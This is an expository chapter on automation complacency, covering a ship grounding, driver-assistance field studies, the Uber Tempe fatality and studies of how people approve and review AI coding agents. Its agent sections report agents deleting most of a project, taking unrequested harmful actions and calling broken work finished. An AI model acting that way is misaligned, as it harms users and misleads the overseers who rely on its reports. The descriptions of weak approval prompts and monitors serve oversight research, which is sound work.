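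About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed and does not correct for wind and current. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimated position while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

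Nobody noticed the GPS error until the ship had run aground the following night. The NTSB said it had gone undetected for more than 34 hours, although the cable had first come loose only about 33 and a half hours before the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots repeated its error and gave no independent check. They had to read the display to get the coordinates, but all of them said they had not seen the letters beside the numbers.

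The officers could have checked the GPS against the ship's second, independent navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the captain had it checked just after the grounding. Two officers said they had compared the two systems from time to time. The NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately, because the difference would have been hard to miss as the ship drifted further off course. The third officer to stand watch treated Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

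The officers missed other chances in the last few hours. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and the buoy probably marked a wreck instead. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts told the second officer about red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later about blue and white water ahead, but he only acknowledged the reports and took no action.

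The ship also had a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. It was still set to zero, as it was in harbours. If someone had reset it, the alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers were experienced but checked little. The NTSB suggested that they may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It cited the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as evidence that people are poor monitors of automation. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

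The officers had seen the GPS fail before. It would lose its signal for a few minutes at a time, the position on the radar map would jump about, and a loud alarm would usually sound. These failures were obvious, and the officers seem to have learned from them to wait for the alarm. But the alarm worked by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, with the same heading and speed, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent. The officers' experience was a good guide to brief signal losses but not to this kind of failure, which they had not met before.

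Long experience explains the second officer's trust in the GPS less well. He had joined the ship only on 1 May and began to stand watches alone after three weeks of training, so he had not spent years using the GPS on this ship. He may have learned to trust it from colleagues who had, or brought the habit from earlier ships.

*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) criticises the NTSB's judgement of the officers. The accident report cites research showing that a prominent display biases people's decisions, then faults the officers for failing to recognise repeated signs that the ship was off course. Those signs are easy to pick out once you know where the ship was, but on the bridge they came one at a time, to officers looking at a detailed map that showed the ship exactly where it was supposed to be.

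## Driver assistance: how attention changes over weeks of use

Ordinary drivers now supervise automation, as ship's officers do, but with much less training. Researchers have put cameras in drivers' cars to record how they behave in the first few weeks of use.

Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with lane centring, which steers the car. Most such systems are meant for motorways. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, because the system may fail to detect an obstacle, and the car will then continue towards it without warning.

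### How a car checks attention

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. Carmakers therefore infer attention from behaviour. Many cars have a torque sensor, which registers small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver is holding it. It cannot detect where the driver is looking. Other cars have touch sensors, or cameras that track the driver's head or eyes.

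If the car detects no sign of attention for a while, it shows a reminder. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the first reminder was silent. It consisted of a small grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. If the driver still did nothing, the tones became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver could not use automatic steering again on that trip.

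### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, has run several month-long field studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, in which ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's controls, or took both hands off the wheel.

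IIHS first reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start. It then found errors in how analysts had coded the video, and a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) raised the figure to more than three times. Drivers using only adaptive cruise control, who still had to steer, were no more disengaged than when they drove unaided. Having to steer may have kept them attentive, although only four of the ten kept using cruise control by itself, and only infrequently.

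*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 29 drivers. Group A consisted of the original ten, so its results do not independently confirm the first study. The ten drivers in group B drove the cars after a software update that kept the automatic steering engaged more continuously. The nine in group C drove them after a second update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. This time the researchers' main measure of distraction also included eating, drinking, grooming and reaching for things. The table shows the share of motorway driving time each group spent on activities counted as distraction, as given in the preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024).

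| Group | Driving unaided, weeks 1–2 | Driving unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were about half as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it. They seem to have been wary of the system. In the second two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, and they were more distracted with it than without it. Similarly, people in the choice experiments checked at first but stopped after a few harmless outcomes.

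These percentages come from very little driving. Group A was recorded using Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second, so 18.8 percent amounts to about 11 minutes of distraction among all ten drivers. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant, though group B's was. According to IIHS's correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the later analysis of the same drivers, however, the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and unaided driving in the second fortnight. From the first fortnight of Pilot Assist to the second, the odds rose about nine and a half times, and the share of time with both hands off went from 0.5 to 6.2 percent.

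Some of the increase may have come from a change in who was using the system. Both groups used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues think some people tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If careful drivers stop using a system, the remaining users will be less attentive on average, even if nobody's habits have changed.

Group C did not show the expected rise, because its members were already distracted nearly a third of the time in the first fortnight. They may have relaxed within a few trips. Each drove with Pilot Assist for about two hours in that fortnight, compared with 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups, and a two-week average would hide a change that took only a few days. But the group also differed in other ways. Its members drove at least 100 motorway miles a week, and the researchers had changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits.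 Either difference, or the updated software, could have made the group less attentive from the start.

Reagan and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell, Simmons and others, who tested drivers before and after six weeks of using partial automation. After the six weeks, the drivers' mental workload was still higher with the automation than without it, and it had fallen since the first test only on the simpler of two motorways. Drivers may therefore relax mainly on roads where they expect little to happen.

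### Learning the timing of the reminders

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with the car's Autopilot system on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. They ended 98 percent of the reminders at the first, silent stage.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Reminders that escalated to a later stage fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The drop in escalations alone is therefore not enough to show that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

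But a driver can prevent an escalation by nudging the wheel in time, then go back to a phone. The video suggests that drivers learned to do this. The researchers compared drivers' behaviour in weeks one and four, during first-stage reminders and the ten seconds before and after them. The share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner than before once a reminder had ended. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if you train people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

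The time drivers spent looking at the road may have changed little. Around the first-stage reminders, they spent nine percentage points more time looking down or over their shoulders, but eight points less looking at the car's display.

The torque sensor did not reliably detect whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was apparently not turning it enough to register. In 126 cases, the driver produced the required torque with a knee or another part of the body. Some of the extra reminders in week four could therefore have come from drivers holding the wheel more lightly.

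Drivers had many chances to learn how the reminders worked, because one came every few minutes and ignoring it soon set off a sound and eventually made the system unavailable. Looking away from the road rarely had any consequence. In the choice experiments, people's choices depended most on which option usually turned out better, and in these cars that option was to answer the reminder and then look away again.

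The reminders may still have made the drivers safer. Other research has linked longer periods of inattention to a higher crash risk, so several short lapses could be less dangerous than one long one. But IIHS warns that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

With only 14 drivers in the study, one person can have a large effect on the results. Four drivers ignored the reminders long enough to lose the use of Autopilot. This happened 16 times in all, 12 of them to the same driver. All the drivers were also getting used to a new car, which may explain some of the change. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, so they did not measure how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip.

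### Attention within a single drive

Attention can also decline within a single trip, for reasons that have little to do with trust. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment with Texas Tech University in which 60 licensed drivers used a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. They travelled along a foggy road for 40 minutes, passing a stopped car every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out dangerously into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did.

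The drivers' accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent during the test, according to Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019). The decline occurred between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers also raised fewer false alarms over time, so part of the decline may reflect a growing reluctance to press the button.

The automation's past success can't easily explain this result. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation could not detect the dangerous cars, and had taken away their phones, but the drivers still missed more hazards as time went on.

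Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think monitoring is so dull that people's minds wander, in which case giving drivers more to do might help, while others think it is exhausting, in which case more work would make things worse. The Rice and Texas Tech team favoured exhaustion, because drivers missed more hazards when the stopped cars came more often or in unpredictable places. Drivers also reported high workload and stress. However, drivers in the harder conditions did worse throughout, and their detection rate did not fall significantly faster than that of other drivers. The experiment therefore shows that busier monitoring is harder, but gives weaker evidence about why performance falls over time.

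The drivers were about 20 years old on average and took part for course credit. They judged hundreds of cars, each visible for only a third of a second, whereas the driver of a real car may go weeks without seeing the system miss a hazard.

### From distraction to crashes

None of these studies shows how much the loss of attention raises the risk of a crash. The field studies measured what drivers did with their hands and eyes, and they had far too few drivers and miles to compare crash rates. Eating with one hand while the car steers may be safer than eating while steering. Reagan and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with the automation than without it. But they note that nobody has demonstrated this, and that drivers who feel supported may do more distracting things.

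The participants were volunteers who knew cameras were filming them, which could have made them more careful than usual. They were also borrowing the cars, so their behavior in the first month may not resemble an owner's in the second year. The technology has since changed. The Volvos dated from 2017, and Autopilot did not yet use the Tesla's cabin camera to monitor the driver.

Crash investigations show how badly a lapse of attention can end, but not how often it does.

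### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to eventually drive without supervision on mapped routes, but during testing a human operator had to watch the road and take over if necessary. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

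The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

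The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

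The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond quickly when alerted to a failure but, like the officers of the Royal Majesty, she missed one that she could have noticed in time only by looking.

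The NTSB called the Uber operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Laboratory researchers have trouble deciding how often a person ought to look, but here the standard was clear because watching the road was her main task and Uber banned phones. It is harder to show that the system's past success caused the lapse, because the NTSB analysed her glances only on the day of the crash and can't tell whether she had been more careful on her early trips. She had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, which suggests a habit or a plan more than a gradual loss of concentration. The NTSB relied on laboratory research, including the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, to connect her behaviour with the reliability of automation.

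Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change left the driver without a colleague who could help watch the road and whose presence was a reminder to pay attention. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations of the collision, that braking prevented it in 17 of 20 variations.

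Uber was also supervising its operators, using a camera in each car that filmed them. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Because supervisors checked so rarely, other operators probably broke the rule without being caught.

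The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash. Her clean record was therefore weak evidence of good performance, like that of a machine whose silent failures nobody looks for.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

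### Hands-free driving and cameras

Some newer cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and use a camera to check that they are watching the road. This deals with the main weakness of a torque sensor, which can mistake a nudge of the wheel for attention. But two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that a camera can still miss a distracted driver. Both involved Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, and the NTSB investigated them together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

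In each case, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away. In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was distracted, probably by the car's navigation system. Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that this distraction came from "overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". People also look at navigation screens in cars without automation, so the finding is partly a judgement about why this driver was not watching the road.

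The second crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about complacency because the driver was impaired by alcohol and might have crashed even while paying attention. The NTSB again cited overreliance, but the driver was also probably using a phone and travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

The NTSB found that Ford's camera-based driver monitoring did not effectively limit visual distraction and let glances away from the road go unnoticed. Driver-monitoring systems also can't distinguish someone watching the road from someone holding a phone in front of their face, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*.

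The crashes show that drivers can still over-rely on automation when a camera is monitoring them. They don't show whether drivers of hands-free cars become less attentive over weeks of use, as some of the Volvo drivers did, because a crash investigation mostly concerns the trip on which the crash happened. A camera that detects most long glances away could slow that decline, but drivers might learn which glances and postures it accepts, much as the Tesla drivers learned how long they could leave the wheel alone. To find out, researchers would have to film the same drivers in their first week and again months later, and judge their attention independently of the car's monitoring.

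## AI agents: how approval and review change with experience

AI coding agents can log each time a user approves an action, refuses one or interrupts the work, so much of the data on how people supervise them already exists. To learn how drivers' attention changes over a month, researchers had to put cameras in cars. In 2026 companies and researchers published several sets of these logs, along with surveys and a large experiment. Most suggest that people approve more and check less as they gain experience. But coding agents also improved quickly over the same period, so some of the change may be justified trust instead of habituation.

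### How a coding agent asks, and how users stop it asking

In its manual mode, Claude Code reads a project's files freely but asks before making edits or running commands. OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands without asking. It needs approval to go outside, for example to use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox.

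A user who tires of the prompts has several ways to stop them. Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, and Claude Code has a similar option, "Yes, don't ask again", listed in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Users can also write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, or they can change mode. Pressing Shift and Tab switches Claude Code from manual approval to a mode that accepts file edits, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and an optional bypass mode turns the prompts off altogether. (Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used an automatic check instead of asking the user. Anthropic's usage figures below come from before that change.)

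Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways users respond when approval prompts become frustrating. Some give the agent full access. Others write rules that are too broad. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. The rest keep answering the prompts but approve commands they do not fully understand.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that reading an approval prompt may not help, because it shows the command and not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. They analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 the user had allowed all actions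 in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because few people write a public report when nothing has gone wrong.

### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

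In February 2026 Anthropic reported that more experienced users of Claude Code used full automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The report measured interruptions per turn, which is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

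Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise agents, not neglect. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes their more frequent interruptions as a sign that they are still actively monitoring the agent.

The two averages don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40 percent of experienced users' sessions run on automatic approval and nobody interrupts them. If all sessions have the same number of turns, interruptions in 15 percent of turns in the remaining sessions would still give an overall rate of 9 percent. Anthropic would need to publish the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone to support its interpretation.

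People also interrupt agents for many reasons that have little to do with safety. In 32 percent of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic's five common reasons do not include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

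Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for both trends. Claude Code starts new users on manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. And, as in the Volvo study, less trusting people may have quit early, so that those who remained were more trusting.

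There is some evidence that the trust was justified, since a better agent needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted some silent failures as successes. Anthropic treats fewer interventions by its staff as good news, but it also treats more interruptions by its customers as reassuring. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the agent made.

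Anthropic found that the longest 0.1 percent of agent turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, but if better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that capability was not the only cause and suggests that experienced users were gradually coming to trust the tool. The steady growth doesn't settle whether that trust was deserved, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

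Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude did more per instruction when the person knew more about the subject of the work. Delegating more therefore doesn't necessarily mean being less able to judge the result. An expert may need to watch fewer steps because they can tell quickly whether the outcome is right.

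### What people refuse

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The company suggests that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate, such as Anthropic's earlier figure of 93 percent, does not by itself prove that users approve prompts out of fatigue. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues had a separate AI agent, which does not get tired, review requests to leave the sandbox, and it approved about 99 percent. Claude Code's users refused 3 percent of prompts, a higher rate than that reviewer's, although the two companies' prompts cover different actions.

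The comparison with plans is more informative. The 39 percent figure shows that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they ignore prompts. A user may reject a plan, which is written in ordinary language, just to ask for a different approach, but users rarely have a reason to want a different version of a command that runs a test.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts altogether are stronger evidence of reduced supervision. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among active users of the command-line version in June 2026, 49.5 percent had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

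Even so, some of these users may have had good reasons. A user might bypass the prompts only on a disposable machine, and the figures do not separate such sessions from those on important projects. Anthropic also published the figures when announcing its own automatic check to replace manual approval, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly manual approval works.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

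To measure how well people review prompts, researchers need to know which ones deserve refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work with its agent in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

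Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable from the information available. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The planted command was dangerous however well the agent had behaved before, so improvement in the agent cannot justify these approvals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attention than the usage figures. But habituation during the session explains only part of the result. About 83 percent of testers approved the command even when it came early, before they had seen many prompts, and the approval rate was another 12 percentage points higher when it came later. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, or may never have read them carefully.

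The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if a command deleted files in the test environment, while reading every prompt slowed them down. A developer with months of unsaved work on the machine might check more carefully, so people with something to lose may catch more than 13.6 percent. Low stakes explain the decline less well, since the stakes were the same throughout a session.

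The decline may have another explanation, because Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that saw the command late. The catch rate would then appear to fall with repetition even if nobody's attention had changed.

If the decline is real, it could come from habituation or from learning. Someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Researchers could separate these causes by changing how the approval prompt looks. A new design should restore attention lost through repetition, but it should have less effect on people who have stopped reading because they expect the commands to be harmless.

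People working on real projects sometimes approve harmful actions by AI agents. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as judged by an AI model. This figure cannot be used to estimate how often users catch harmful actions in real work, because flagged sessions are not typical and the figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused.

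The refusal rate was much higher in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who had to approve each action separately refused about 60 percent of these.

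These people had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests were ones they should refuse, whereas each tester faced a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. They had also practised judging examples, and their task involved familiar things like payments instead of shell commands. This suggests that people can review requests reasonably well when problems are common and easy to understand. But Yan also found that another group, who set standing rules in advance, allowed more of the overreaching actions, even though they faced only about 11 prompts instead of 18. They had mostly chosen to have the agent ask them, and then said yes. So having fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people read each one more carefully.

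### Seven months of code review

People who review finished code have more time to think than people who approve a command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before they are accepted. From public projects on the website GitHub, they selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

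The researchers divided the reviews into ten stages of each reviewer's experience. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the first stage and 42.4 percent in the last, so even then most reviews did not approve the code. Over the same span, the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and reviewers wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

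Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload.

Some evidence supports the workload explanation. The typical time between an agent submitting its code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting time, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading. Reviewers who took longer were not significantly more likely to become more approving. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, whereas overloaded reviewers might be expected to approve more code of every kind.

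The fall in approval of human-written code makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general, but it does little to distinguish trust from habituation. Reviewers could have become used to agents' code in particular, or that code could have improved while people's did not. The comparison is also between groups in different months rather than the same reviewers over time.

Yu and colleagues rely mainly on reviewers' comments to separate trust from habituation. They argue that someone with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. This argument is weak because a reviewer can sensibly inspect an agent's work less if the agent really has become more reliable. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection. People usually comment when they find something to criticise, so better code would receive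 fewer comments even from someone who read every line. That would also explain why comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rate rose most.

A better test separates the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If the agents were improving, approval should rise over the months for new and experienced reviewers alike. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each reviewer and found that approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done, and hardly at all with the date. This makes a change in the reviewers the more likely explanation. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, and half the reviewers had done about 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those.

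Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, which may have improved, since developers updated all four of the main agents during 2025. If the share of submissions good enough to approve rose from 28 to 42 percent, a reviewer who stayed just as careful would produce the observed approval rates. If the share stayed at 28 percent, at least 14 of every 42 approvals, or a third, would be mistakes by the end. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to check a sample of early and late approvals for defects without knowing which were which.

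### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An AI agent's commands can do harm that never appears in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review both commands and code. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. This was most common for using the internet or other connected tools, at 36 percent, and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent.

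Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were nearly as likely as the others to approve its actions without close review (61 percent against 67, a difference that could be due to chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70 percent against 43). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People working on systems where a failure could physically hurt someone also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

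The survey took place at one point in time, so it does not establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Some developers may have learned about the risks because their own loose approvals had led to trouble. But developers who knew about the risks clearly did not check more closely than others. Similarly, people in Barron and Yechiam's experiment overestimated the chance of a loss and still took the gamble.

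Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace approval with other forms of supervision. If so, we would expect people who give agents more freedom to protect themselves in other ways. Wu and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. However, 57 percent of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The researchers did not test whether the developers who watched most closely also approved most freely, as we would expect if Anthropic is right.

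Developers may review code more carefully than actions because they find problems in it more often. In the survey, 41 percent said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39 percent often received work that looked plausible but was wrong. As reasons for interrupting an agent, 65 percent cited a misunderstood task and 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command. Reviewing code therefore regularly catches problems, while reading an approval prompt seldom does. This fits the choice experiments by Roth and colleagues, in which people mostly did what usually worked, and it could also explain why users reject many plans but few commands.

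Another possible explanation is that code review is an established practice with tools that show exactly what has changed, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work and people must predict what the action will do. Developers who inspected those line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

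These findings rely on developers' self-reports. The 64 percent figure does not measure complacency, because approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable. A single survey also cannot show whether anyone's habits changed.

### The reasons people give for checking less

In another survey, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents with more experience of agents were more willing to take risks for a larger payoff and more inclined to trust an agent over themselves. Worry about relying on AI too much did not vary with use. The survey compared different people, so these differences may partly arise because more trusting people use agents more.

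*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which collected engineers' accounts at two points in time, reports a different pattern. Both times, the engineers said that using AI effectively required scepticism and active steering. But people can keep believing they should check while checking less, so their accounts are better evidence of their standards than of their behaviour.

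Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about change in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32 percent said they paid less attention after an agent had worked reliably several times. The researchers think the first figure is probably too low, because people were reporting their own carelessness.

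Many practitioners say they relax their supervision selectively. In the survey, 77 percent checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Anthropic's own engineers similarly said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were low-stakes or easy to check, and that they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Clicking through routine requests does little harm if people really do save their attention for risky ones. But someone has to read a request to notice that it is risky, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

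People sometimes check less for reasons unrelated to trust. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, would test the result without reading anything. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow. A user who has clicked "allow" 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may still want to see the next request before it is approved.

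The same person can also show both trust and habituation. One interviewee paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, which could be a reasonable response to evidence. They also relaxed when the agent worked in a controlled environment, where a mistake would do less damage, and said there were too many requests to go through them all. They had worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring".

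## After a failure: how long closer checking lasts, and how to sustain it

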